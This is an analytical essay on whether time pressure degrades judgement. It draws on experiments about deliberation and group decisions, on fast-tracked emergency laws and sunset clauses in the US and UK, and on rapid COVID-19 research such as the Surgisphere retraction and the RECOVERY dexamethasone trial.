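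In a working paper, *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook warn that earlier experiments on deliberation may have lacked suitable controls, or that participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Such guessing is a serious concern when people answer the same question twice, since they may take the repetition as a hint that their first answer was wrong. It is less of a concern in Sultan and colleagues' experiment, in which each person judged each headline once.

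### When extra time makes no difference

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen or heard it before, even when it is false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. If people relied on familiarity more when they were in a hurry, a short public debate would favour whichever side repeated its slogans most often.

Three experiments at the University of Mannheim tested this possibility. Participants first sorted trivia statements, such as "A wombat takes 14 days to digest a meal", by subject or for some other unrelated purpose. After a short break, they judged whether each statement in a mix of old and new ones was true, either under a very short time limit or with no limit.

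| Participants | Time limit in the hurried group | Repeated statements judged true | New statements judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.65 seconds | 61% | 51% |
| 149 | 1 second | 57% | 52% |
| 98 | set for each person, 0.78 seconds on average | 59% | 48% |

The percentages combine the hurried and unhurried groups because the time limit made no significant difference to the effect of repetition in any of the three experiments. Across the three, repetition shifted judgements by 0.45 standard deviations under time pressure and by 0.54 without it. The combined results were about 16 times more likely if time pressure does not strengthen the effect than if it does. Sultan and colleagues' data are consistent with this. Their participants tended to believe headlines they found familiar, but this tendency was slightly weaker under time pressure.

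In the second and third Mannheim experiments, hurried participants were also no worse at telling true statements from false ones, which seems to conflict with the results for headlines. One explanation is that people either know a piece of trivia or do not, and those who know it can recall it almost at once, whereas a headline often contains something to reason about, such as an unlikely event or an unfamiliar source. Another is that the clock in these two experiments started only after participants had heard the whole statement, so they may have already done some of their thinking. If the first explanation is right, haste reduces accuracy only when people could have used the extra time to reason, at least when they judge isolated statements alone.

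### Facts that only one member knows

Members of a group can also use time to tell one another what they know. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which members can identify the right answer only by pooling facts that each of them alone holds. In Bowman and Wittenbaum's *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), groups of three had to choose the better of two imaginary cholesterol drugs under high or low time pressure. Before the discussion, no fact supporting the better drug was known to all three members.

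A made-up example shows why time should matter. Suppose drug A has four advantages, which all three members of a group know. Drug B has six, and each member knows a different two of them. Everyone therefore prefers A at first, four advantages to two, and an immediate vote would be unanimous and wrong. To prefer B, a member must hear at least three of B's other four advantages from her colleagues.

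If each member has time to mention a random 30% of the facts she knows, the chance that a colleague hears enough to prefer B is about 8%. It rises to 48% if members mention 60% of their facts and to 95% if they mention 90%. The short discussion also consists largely of facts everybody already knew. All three members know each advantage of A, so it has a 66% chance of being mentioned, compared with 30% for an advantage of B, which only one member knows. The group may take the discussion as confirmation that A is better.

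Bowman and Wittenbaum found that time pressure affected both how the groups discussed the drugs and how well they performed. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on groups, concludes that time pressure generally impairs performance because it limits people's capacity to think. The review distinguishes performance from productivity, which also accounts for the time spent. A committee that decides slightly less well in half the time may be more productive. Similarly, the drought-stricken council did better to stop after five reports than after eleven.

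More time doesn't guarantee that a group will find the right answer. *Process gains in group decision making* altered the task so that only the members' own limitations could keep them from solving it. These groups did better than ordinary ones, but some still chose wrongly. For instance, someone who has already settled on drug A may discount what she hears about drug B, and another half hour of discussion won't necessarily change that.

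Karau and Kelly (2004), in *Time Pressure and Team Performance*, use their Attentional Focus Model to explain how haste could help in some tasks and harm in others. They first proposed the model in a 1992 study of groups with scarce and ample time. According to the model, people under time pressure concentrate on whatever seems most important for finishing the task. This can help a group that would otherwise wander off the subject, but it is harmful in a hidden profile, because a fact that only one person mentions can easily seem unimportant.

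*Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure* (Kearney, 2022) reports an experiment with 142 four-person teams in which time pressure harmed mixed-gender teams more than single-gender teams. When members of mixed teams felt more hurried, they withdrew more from the team, and the team benefited less from sharing and working through information. This is a problem for the argument that diverse groups make better decisions because their members know different things, since that advantage appears only if members keep talking to one another.

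*Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion?*, a study of 111 project teams, suggests that good management can prevent much of the harm from time pressure. When leaders managed the team's time well, the pressure that members felt mostly improved performance. When leaders did not, a little pressure helped but any more was harmful. Because the teams had real deadlines, the finding is more relevant to public bodies than most laboratory results are. But the study measured perceived pressure, and badly run projects may both feel rushed and perform poorly.

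### One minute in groups of five

The strongest evidence for fast deliberation comes from a live audience of 5,180 people. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked them eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question. They then formed groups of five to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight alone again.

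The average of four groups' answers, from twenty people who had talked for a minute, had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's answers before discussion. Individuals' errors also fell by 31% on average after discussion. For questions that nobody had discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%, so a second attempt without discussion helped very little.

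It may seem odd that so few people could beat so many. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but it leaves any error that people share. The typical error of an average of *n* independent answers is

√(bias² + spread² / *n*)

where bias is the shared error and spread is how far answers typically scatter around their own average. Suppose a crowd's guesses about the tower are 100 metres too low on average. Adding more people cannot bring the error below 100 metres. Now suppose that discussion reduces the bias to 20 metres, while the groups' answers have a spread of 100 metres. One group's answer has a typical error of 102 metres, slightly worse than the crowd's, but an average of four groups has a typical error of only 54.

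Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' initial guesses. Answers converged within each group but moved further apart between groups. The method depends on keeping the groups separate so that their errors do not become correlated.

The experiment shows that a minute of discussion can be much better than none, so discussion does not have to be slow to be useful. But no group had more than a minute, so the experiment leaves open whether more time would have made discussion more accurate.

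Researchers have repeated the main result several times. In the most recent of these studies, *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) put 500 people into four-person online chatrooms and gave them five minutes per question. The groups' agreed answers had 39% less error than the averages of their members' initial guesses, a large effect of 0.95 standard deviations. The chatrooms recorded every message, so the researchers could also study why the agreed answers were more accurate.

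Some groups combined their initial guesses, while others broke the problem into parts, for example by comparing the Eiffel Tower to a 100-storey building and multiplying by the height of a storey. Groups that did more of this kind of reasoning tended to have smaller errors, although the correlation was weak (−0.20). All the groups had the same five minutes, so the number of words in a conversation is a rough measure of its pace. It had no significant relationship with error.

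In a further experiment with 60 groups, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told half of them to break each problem into parts and half to share and combine their guesses. The groups that broke problems into parts made errors that were 0.26 standard deviations smaller (p = 0.04). Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, praises the team for announcing its analysis in advance and sharing its data, but points out that 30 groups per condition are too few for a well-powered test, which is a fair reservation about the size of the effect. In a third experiment, with 160 people, breaking problems into parts reduced errors more when people did it together than when they did it alone.

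The questions in these experiments suit a short discussion. Participants need only everyday knowledge, nobody has a reason to mislead anyone else, and a group can work out a rough figure within minutes. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not apply to questions with categorical answers. The town's choice between a reservoir and rationing is categorical, although estimating how much water each would provide is a numerical question.

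### Seeing the evidence or only the choices

Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (*Learning Through Imitation*, 2026) measured what a group loses when its members see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. A coin toss selected either an urn with six red balls and four green or one with six green and four red. In each of 20 rounds, every participant guessed the majority colour and then saw one ball drawn at random from the urn. The 606 participants each played ten of these games and earned $20 if a randomly chosen guess was right and $5 if it was wrong.

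Some participants saw only their own draws. Others belonged to groups of eight and also saw the other members' guesses, draws, or both. By the sixth round, a perfect reasoner working alone would be right 68% of the time, compared with 80% after seeing the others' guesses and 90% after seeing their draws. Real participants did worse, but the conditions ranked in the same order. Averaged over all rounds, seeing guesses improved accuracy by 7.6 percentage points over working alone, and seeing draws instead of guesses added another 7.8.

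The experiment measured time in rounds rather than minutes, and the differences changed as the game went on.

| Comparison | Gain in rounds 2 to 10, in points | Gain in rounds 11 to 20, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing others' guesses, compared with working alone | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| Seeing others' draws, compared with seeing their guesses | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Eight members instead of four, when draws and guesses are public | 8.2 | 4.9 |
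| Eight members instead of four, when only guesses are public | 1.9 | −0.2 |

Early guesses reflect very little evidence, so seeing them does not help much, and seeing the draws helps considerably more. This advantage shrinks as the guesses come to reflect more evidence. This suggests that members of a group with a close deadline should spend their limited time sharing their evidence rather than announcing their conclusions. One weakness of this comparison is that the participants who saw only draws took part online through one university, while those who saw only guesses sat in a laboratory at another. Agranov and colleagues ran a different condition in both places, though, and found similar behaviour.

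Doubling the size of the group made no significant difference in the last row of the table, as one would expect from the theorem about people who see only one another's choices. Larger groups did gain when both draws and guesses were public. But the researchers did not run small groups that saw only draws, so the experiment cannot show whether larger groups would gain as much from the draws alone.

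Participants who saw both draws and guesses were about five percentage points more accurate than those who saw only draws, although the statistical evidence is weaker here (p < 0.1). A perfect reasoner would have gained nothing from the guesses, since they add no information to the draws. But people miscount, especially when the numbers of red and green balls are close. In those cases, participants chose the colour that was ahead 73% of the time when they saw only draws and 79% of the time when they also saw guesses. When one colour was far ahead, they mostly ignored the others' guesses.

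Copying others can therefore help a group whose members have more evidence than they can easily process, provided some of them still look at the evidence. In a similar experiment with pairs, which Agranov and colleagues cite, seeing the other person's guesses had no significant benefit, so the result may depend on having enough people to copy.

### From minutes to weeks

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of haste. In a real emergency, officials have less time, but they also have worse evidence and consult fewer people, and any of these could cause a bad decision. Comparing rushed laws with slow ones therefore would not show whether haste was the cause. Sultan and colleagues randomly assigned people to two groups and gave both the same headlines, so the three-point loss is due to the time limit.

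If taking about a second away from a typical answer lowers accuracy by three points, we still can't infer whether taking a week away from a month-long debate would do more harm or less. An extra second lets a reader notice that a story is implausible. In an extra week, people can look up a source, ask an expert, repeat a calculation or hear from someone who was away. Participants in these experiments could do almost none of this, so the experiments may greatly understate how much time helps a public debate.

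The experiments may also overstate the benefit of extra time, because nobody in the laboratory uses it to spread false claims, recruit supporters or wear down opponents. Tobacco companies needed time to publicise misleading studies, and a debate that lasts for weeks gives such campaigns more opportunity than a five-minute chatroom conversation. People in a long public debate also commit themselves in front of friends and colleagues, which can make it harder for them to change their minds later.

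Most of these experiments also fix the evidence at the start. They could help to predict whether JCVI members would have misread a trial report if they had to read it in one evening, but they could not show what the committee would have gained by waiting for better evidence. In the urn experiment, evidence arrives gradually, but the participants, unlike the committee, know exactly how reliable each piece of evidence is and that more is coming.

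A more direct test would randomly assign similar groups to answer the same question, using the same materials, within an hour, a day or two weeks. Researchers would need a question whose answer they could check later, such as next month's hospital admissions, and a way to record what people did between meetings. None of the experiments above varied discussion time by days. Citizens' assemblies meet over weeks, but their organisers rarely choose the length at random.

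## Laws passed in emergencies

In an emergency, legislatures sometimes pass laws in days rather than the usual months. The Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* lists the usual intervals between the stages of a British bill, which add up to about ten weeks. In March 2020, Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days. Emergency laws can't isolate the effect of haste as an experiment can, but they show what real legislators get wrong when they have only days or weeks, and what they later correct.

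The question of which law to pass rarely has a single right answer, but people can check whether a law's text does what its supporters intended. If police charge people under a section that doesn't apply to them, somebody has made a mistake. People can also ask whether the law served a widely shared aim, such as preventing bank failures, better than the alternatives would have.

The table gives the timetables of three emergency laws, counted from the government's proposal. Each law had a sunset clause, which ends a law or some of its powers on a set date unless legislators renew them.

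| Law | Proposed | Became law | Days | First expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | 19 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 37 | December 2005, for some surveillance powers |
| US bank rescue | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 | December 2009 |
| UK Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 | March 2022, for most powers |

### The USA PATRIOT Act

Eight days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft gave congressional leaders a proposal to widen the government's surveillance powers. Senator Patrick Leahy, who led the Senate's negotiations, described what followed in a speech in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001). Ashcroft spent an hour and three-quarters at a hearing of Leahy's committee. Some members didn't get to question him and sent written questions instead, which he had not answered when the Senate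 took its final vote a month later. Senate leaders also skipped the committee stage at which members normally amend a bill. A House committee had substantially revised its own version, but the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposed the law, complained that Republican leaders replaced it with a text close to the Senate's on the morning of the vote.

The negotiations still changed the bill. Leahy listed ten improvements, including measures against money laundering and further checks on the new powers. The administration tried and failed to remove the sunset clause, although the clause did not cover some controversial powers, such as secret searches. Leahy also warned that many of the powers would apply to all kinds of criminal investigation, not only to terrorism, and then urged senators to pass the bill. More time would not have revealed that problem, because senators already knew about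 it.

Few legislators seem to have foreseen what the government would do with Section 215. It let investigators demand "any tangible thing", when previously they could demand only four types of business record (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). In 2013, leaks by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using Section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. According to Free Government Information, the board recommended ending the programme, with two members dissenting.

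The dates suggest that haste does not explain the bulk collection of telephone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Congress had more than four years to think before it renewed the section in March 2006. In renewing it, Congress required investigators to have reasonable grounds to believe that the records they sought were relevant to an investigation. Two months later, a secret court accepted the government's argument that the whole country's telephone records were relevant. The government relied on the 2006 wording, and secrecy kept most people from finding out how it was being applied.

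### The bank rescue

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for authority to spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets that banks could not sell. His draft was three pages long and barred courts from reviewing his decisions. Within nine days, negotiators restored some court review, split the money into instalments, gave taxpayers a stake in the rescued firms, and created an inspector general and an oversight panel.

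The House rejected this version on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and American share prices fell by almost 9% that day. The Senate passed an amended bill on 1 October, and the House accepted it two days later by 263 to 171. The amendments raised the limit on insured bank deposits from $100,000 to $250,000, which could help calm a panic. They also added unrelated tax breaks, including one for makers of children's wooden arrows.

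It is hard to say whether the extra four days improved anyone's judgement. The fall in share prices was new evidence about what rejecting the bill might do, but it also frightened members, and the tax breaks gave some of them a separate reason to change their votes.

The larger correction came after the law had passed. During the debate, several economists had argued that the government should buy shares in the banks rather than their bad assets. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would spend $250 billion this way, and in November, less than six weeks after the law passed, it abandoned the original plan. The Treasury could make this change under the same law because Congress had defined a troubled asset to include almost any financial instrument that the Treasury thought it necessary to buy.

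Legislators also failed to require banks to lend the money or to report how they used it, and Congress had to tighten the limits on executives' pay in February 2009. The Congressional Budget Office eventually put the programme's net cost at about $31 billion, far below the $700 billion that had alarmed voters. The Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer were also intervening heavily at the time, so the low cost doesn't prove that the law ended the panic.

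### The Coronavirus Act

The House of Lords Library's *Fast tracking legislation* records that the Coronavirus Bill completed its Commons stages four days after ministers introduced it, and its Lords stages two days later. MPs had one day to debate more than 300 pages. They were largely concerned about how long the powers would last, and the government conceded a vote every six months. The House of Lords Constitution Committee concluded that the pandemic justified the speed.

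One part of the Coronavirus Act let police detain people who might be infectious. Officers used it against people who had broken lockdown rules, which ministers had made under a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act and found that all of them were wrong. The text limited the power to potentially infectious people, so the mistake was in applying it. Police had to learn two sets of rules within days, and another month of parliamentary debate might have helped mainly by giving them more time to do so.

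MPs approved the temporary powers at each six-monthly vote, but could only accept or reject them as a package. Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act* reports that a committee of MPs later accepted the two-year limit but regretted that Parliament could not amend individual provisions. Ministers could drop provisions early, and they removed the detention power in England in late 2021.

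### How much haste explains

A bad emergency law could result from haste, but also from the fear, secrecy and pressure to be seen to act that come with a crisis. People may also remember the hurried laws that failed and forget the ones that worked. A Law Society witness criticised rushed laws in evidence to the inquiry for the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), and the Society called such laws "invariably bad", but the only fast-tracked law he could name that had turned out redundant or unworkable was the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991.

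Even that example is weaker evidence against haste than its reputation suggests. After a series of dog attacks, MPs agreed to take the bill through all its remaining stages in a sitting that could last until 4 a.m. Critics say the rush caused drafting problems that led to many court cases. But the House of Lords considered the bill at the normal pace, and it still became a standard example of bad law. Kenneth Baker, the minister responsible, blames later amendments that let owners argue endlessly in court over whether a dog was a pit-bull type. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the Lords' timetable makes it harder to blame haste alone.

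The committee heard more persuasive evidence that haste does harm by encouraging officials to attach other proposals to a bill. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told it that officials find this "nearly irresistible" when a bill is going through quickly. After the Omagh bombing of 1998, Parliament passed an anti-terrorism law in two days, and ministers added a conspiracy offence they had long planned. The law's main provision allowed courts to convict people of belonging to a banned organisation on the word of a senior police officer. A decade later, prosecutors in England and Wales knew of no case that had used the law, and prosecutors in Northern Ireland reported that police had never been willing to disclose the intelligence behind an officer's opinion.

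The 2001 British anti-terrorism law, which took a month to pass, also contained a general power to freeze assets, which the government used in 2008 against a failing Icelandic bank. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Business and Planning Bill illustrates challenging of fast-track law-making* reports that in July 2020 the committee again objected to permanent changes in a hurried bill, this one intended to help businesses through the pandemic. In these cases the crisis was the excuse for the additions, but the short timetable made them easier to pass. A rule limiting urgent bills to urgent clauses would address this without slowing those clauses.

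Larger samples of laws could help to separate haste from crisis. *From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 75,000 Italian laws from 1948 to 2016. After Italy's party system began to break down around the end of the Cold War, legislation rose from 261,000 to 475,000 words a quarter. Sentences became 21% longer, and references to other laws roughly doubled. Germany also went through the end of the Cold War and the introduction of the European single market, but its politics remained stable and its laws showed no similar break.

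Their explanation concerns the time voters have to judge a law, rather than the time legislators spend debating it. In their model, an incompetent politician can look capable by passing a useless reform, as long as the next election comes before the reform is implemented and its faults show. Suppose half of all politicians are competent and half of those have a good reform to offer. If a reform has more than a two-in-three chance of being implemented before the election, incompetent politicians pass nothing, because exposure is too likely. If the chance falls to one in three, 30% of them pass a useless reform.

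The Italian data fit this account. In shorter parliaments, less competent members, whom Gratton and colleagues identified by their earnings, introduced 18% more bills and passed 30% more laws. The newer laws also received less discussion, so hurried debate may have had a separate effect. The study measured how clearly legislators wrote their laws, which is only part of whether the laws were right. If this explanation is correct, longer debates would not solve the problem while politicians expect to face voters before the results are known.

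### What happens when a law is due to expire

If legislators cannot examine a law properly before passing it, they can promise to examine it later. The Constitution Committee recommended in 2009 that fast-tracked laws normally contain a sunset clause. The government replied that it would decide case by case. In April 2025, Parliament passed a law in a single day to save a steelworks. Parallel Parliament records that a member of the committee complained in the debate that ministers had not explained why it had no sunset clause.

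An expiry date doesn't guarantee a serious review. After bombings in Guildford and Birmingham in 1974, Parliament passed a terrorism law that would lapse after six months unless MPs renewed it. They renewed versions of it for a quarter of a century, and Parliament then moved many of its provisions into a permanent law. Baker told the committee that the annual debates were valuable, though he acknowledged that MPs always approved the powers. Brice Dickson, a law professor, thought the procedure only looked effective. The debates were short, MPs received little evidence about how the law was working, and the official reviews did not cover whether ordinary criminal law would have been enough.

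Renewal alone can't show which of them was right. Parliament might keep renewing a law because it works, or because nobody checks whether it does. A renewal procedure tracks the truth only if legislators would refuse to renew a law that worked badly.

Section 215 fails this test for most of its history. Liu lists eight extensions between 2005 and 2019, five of them for a year or less. Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, while the telephone programme was running without the public's knowledge. In 2015 Congress let the section lapse for a day and then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restricted what the government could collect. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* argues that this reform needed both the expiry date and Snowden's disclosures. That seems right, since the earlier expiry dates had not led to reform. The disclosures alone might not have been enough either. Lawfare's *The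 Virtue of Sunsets?* suggests that without a deadline, Congress could have kept arguing about the programme and left it in place.

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunset clauses make things worse because legislators who have doubts about a law are more willing to vote for it if they think it will expire, and then it does not expire. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 PATRIOT Act powers that had been due to lapse. But the objection holds only if the doubters had enough votes to block or narrow the original law. They probably did not, since the Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 to 1 in October 2001.

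Congress set no expiry date when it authorised military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. In *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, Lauenroth (2025) thinks an expiry date would almost certainly have led to a narrower authorisation over time. The history of Section 215 makes "almost certainly" look too strong. Regular votes would at least have required members to defend the authorisation in public, but they might still have renewed it unchanged for years.

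Sunset clauses also force decisions, since a power lapses if legislators do nothing. In December 2004 Britain's highest court ruled against a power in the 2001 terrorism law to detain foreign suspects without trial. The power was due to expire the following March, and the government pushed its replacement through Parliament in 17 days, ending with a sitting of about 36 hours. JUSTICE, a legal campaign group, called the deadline "artificial". In March 2020 the US House passed another extension of Section 215 days before it expired, without a committee stage or floor amendments, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The two chambers did not agree in time, and the section lapsed. A review can avoid this rush only if it begins long before the expiry date and someone has already been collecting evidence.

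### Who should decide when time is short

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that legislatures and courts should largely defer to the executive in an emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that the executive has better information and can act faster than judges and legislators, who are just as likely to panic. They later compared the responses to September 11 and to the financial crisis, and found that Congress had given the executive broad powers both times. Posner and Vermeule therefore recommend the shift of power from legislatures to executives that worries Scheuerman.

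The bank rescue is their best evidence, because the Treasury needed wide discretion to replace a bad plan quickly. Yet the bad plan was the Treasury's own, and outside economists had proposed the better one. Congress also contributed more than the theory suggests. In 2001 it insisted on an expiry date that the administration opposed, and in 2008 it added independent overseers within nine days. These changes did little to improve the main decision in either case, but they made it more likely that mistakes would be corrected. Courts contributed late, and the ruling on detention came three years after the law passed, but it still mattered to people held without trial.

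Bruce Ackerman, another American law professor, proposes in *Before the Next Attack* (2006) that emergency powers should become harder to extend the longer they last. The executive could act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the powers for about two months. The next two-month extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and all later ones 80%. Ackerman designed this mainly for powers to detain suspects, but one can compare the thresholds with votes on other emergency laws.

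| Vote | Share of votes in favour |
|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act, US House, October 2001 | 84% |
| Renewal, US House, March 2006 | 67% |
| Renewal, US House, May 2011 | 62% |
| Bank rescue, US House, 3 October 2008 | 61% |
| Renewal of Coronavirus Act powers, House of Commons, September 2020 | 93% |
| Renewal of Coronavirus Act powers, House of Commons, March 2021 | 86% |

If members had voted the same way under an 80% rule, the PATRIOT Act would have passed but both renewals would have failed, while the pandemic powers would have survived. Section 215 would have ended seven years before Snowden's leaks, along with other powers in the same bill, some of which may have been useful. The rule measures agreement, which is weak evidence of accuracy when legislators all rely on the same official briefings. In 2001, the majorities were largest when members knew least. Ackerman's plan is therefore better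 at stopping temporary powers from becoming permanent than at showing whether they work.

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that an emergency need not rule out deliberation, because people can do it beforehand and turn their conclusions into rules and drills. Somebody who has practised resuscitation can act within seconds because others spent years working out what to do. Scarry also describes Switzerland's system of public shelters, which citizens planned and built in peacetime.

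Governments already had plans for all three kinds of emergency, but had mostly kept them private. In April 2008 Treasury officials wrote a memo on what to do if the banking system failed, with options that included buying bad assets and buying stakes in banks. The Coronavirus Act grew out of a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, which officials prepared after an exercise in 2016. The Home Office had drawn up contingency plans for terrorism laws the year before the 1974 bombings, and Clive Walker, another law professor, told the Constitution Committee that the department revealed them only when Parliament was least vigilant. Preparing in private saves drafting time, but Scarry's argument requires that critics also have a chance to find mistakes. Governments could publish their draft emergency bills in quiet years and let committees amend them.

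Britain had already done something like this in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which Parliament debated at length when there was no emergency. Parliament must approve ministers' regulations under the Act within seven days and can amend them, and they lapse after 30 days. But in March 2020 the government chose to rely on the 1984 public health law and a new Act, which gave MPs much less control. Deliberating about rules in advance is of little use if the government can choose other rules in an emergency.

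## Science and public advice in the COVID-19 pandemic

Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, but ministers also needed to know how the virus spread, which treatments worked and how many deaths a lockdown would prevent. Scientists researched these questions, officials turned the research into advice, and the public argued about both. These activities went wrong in different ways. Researchers exposed one unreliable patient dataset within two weeks, but the World Health Organization (WHO) took more than a year to correct its advice on whether the virus was airborne.

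### Research without the usual wait

Before publishing a paper, a scientific journal normally sends it to other scientists for peer review. In the life sciences, publication takes about six months, and an epidemic can be over by then. *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19* cites an estimate that 93% of the studies of the 2003 SARS epidemic appeared after it had ended. In 2020 many scientists therefore posted their work online as preprints, which are papers made public before peer review.

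Fraser, Brierley and colleagues found in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (2021) that scientists had produced over 19,000 papers on COVID-19 by the end of April 2020, about 35% of them preprints. Six months later the total was over 125,000 and the share of preprints had fallen to about 25%. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, scientists posted only 10 preprints about the disease on bioRxiv, a leading server for biology. Journals also moved quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, accepting papers on the disease a median of six days after submission, according to *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links*.

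Open criticism sometimes worked very quickly. A preprint of 31 January 2020 described an "uncanny similarity" between parts of the new virus and HIV. It drew 129 comments on the server, and its authors withdrew it within three days, but people mentioned it in more than 16,000 tweets. Most preprints got far less scrutiny. On the two servers that Fraser and colleagues studied, readers commented on only 16% of COVID-19 preprints. Mill wanted critics to have every opportunity to contest an opinion, and the servers gave them that opportunity, but papers were arriving faster than anyone could read them.

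*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 preprints with the versions that journals later published. A main conclusion in the abstract changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers (about 15) and 7.2% of the papers on other subjects (about 7). With so few papers, the size of the difference is uncertain. Only one of the 184 published versions contradicted its preprint. A bigger problem is that the sample included only papers that journals had published by the end of April 2020. Just 4% of COVID-19 preprints had been published by then, and the worst ones may never have been.

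Preprints of randomised trials seem to have been more stable. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 of them from 2021. Journals had published 119, and all but two of these kept their main conclusion, although more than half changed in some other way.

Both studies measure whether a paper changed, not whether it was right. Journal reviewers can also miss errors, as they did with a major one in May 2020, so a journal article is a poor independent standard of accuracy.

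### Two fast results

On 22 May 2020 The Lancet published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump and others had promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that claimed to have the records of 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals. Patients who took the drug appeared to be about a third more likely to die, and within days the WHO paused its own trial of the drug.

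Other researchers soon noticed that the figures could not be right. For instance, the database contained more Australian deaths than Australia had recorded. According to *COVID-19 therapeutics*, The Lancet warned readers of serious scientific questions about the study on 2 June, the WHO decided to continue its trial on 4 June, and by 5 June several of the paper's authors had retracted it because they could not complete an independent audit of the data.

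Two weeks is quick for a retraction. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* describes a small study of masks that took eight weeks to be retracted. Its authors had misunderstood the limits of their laboratory test, and its reviewers did not notice. But the correction of Surgisphere's work was incomplete. In April the company's owner had co-authored a preprint on another drug, ivermectin, that reported death rates of 0.7% with the drug and 18.6% without it. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* attributes the drug's popularity partly to problematic publications of this kind. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* reports that 15 of 46 retractions of COVID-19 papers gave no reason, so readers could not tell from the notices what was wrong with the papers.

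Over the same months, researchers at Oxford ran a trial called RECOVERY in British hospitals. They enrolled their first patient on 19 March 2020 and announced on 16 June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received only usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the drug reduced deaths from 41.4% to 29.3%. Patients who didn't need oxygen showed no benefit.

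British doctors began to use dexamethasone on the day of the announcement, before the preprint appeared on 22 June and the journal article in July. They were right to, although the announcement contained less detail than a preprint. The Surgisphere study had passed peer review at one of the world's leading medical journals, so peer review evidently doesn't explain why the dexamethasone result was reliable and the Surgisphere study was not.

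The most important difference was randomisation. Suppose a drug has no effect, and 40% of severely ill patients and 10% of mildly ill patients die. Out of 100 patients of each kind, doctors give the drug to 60 of the severely ill and 20 of the mildly ill. Then 26 of the 80 treated patients die (32.5%), compared with 24 of the 120 untreated ones (20%), so the drug appears to increase deaths. Researchers can adjust only for recorded differences between patients. A larger database doesn't remove the bias caused by unrecorded ones, just as a larger crowd could not correct a shared error about the height of the Eiffel Tower. When a computer assigns patients at random, both groups contain roughly the same proportion of severely ill patients.

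The trial also needed to be large because the benefit was modest. With only 200 patients in each group, chance alone would typically move the difference in death rates by about four percentage points, more than the 2.8 points RECOVERY found. The investigators recruited thousands of patients quickly by keeping the trial simple. They used short forms and ordinary hospital staff, tested several drugs under one plan, and chose death as the main outcome because it requires no interpretation. An independent committee reviewed the results as they accumulated, so the investigators could stop a comparison early once its answer was clear, much as in Wald's method.

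The committee did this for hydroxychloroquine. On 5 June, after the data showed no reduction in deaths, the investigators stopped enrolling patients for that drug. Surgisphere's study was right that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients. But nobody could confirm that its data came from real patients, so there is no reason to think the paper would have reported anything different if the drug had worked. RECOVERY could have found a benefit, as it did for dexamethasone, which reduced deaths.

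Haste may have helped the Surgisphere paper get through review, but the lack of access to its data made the error possible. *Open science saves lives* points out that the company had not shared the data. An editor who insisted on seeing the hospital records could have stopped the paper within days. The RECOVERY researchers saved time on paperwork and recruitment but kept the features that would have let them detect their own errors.

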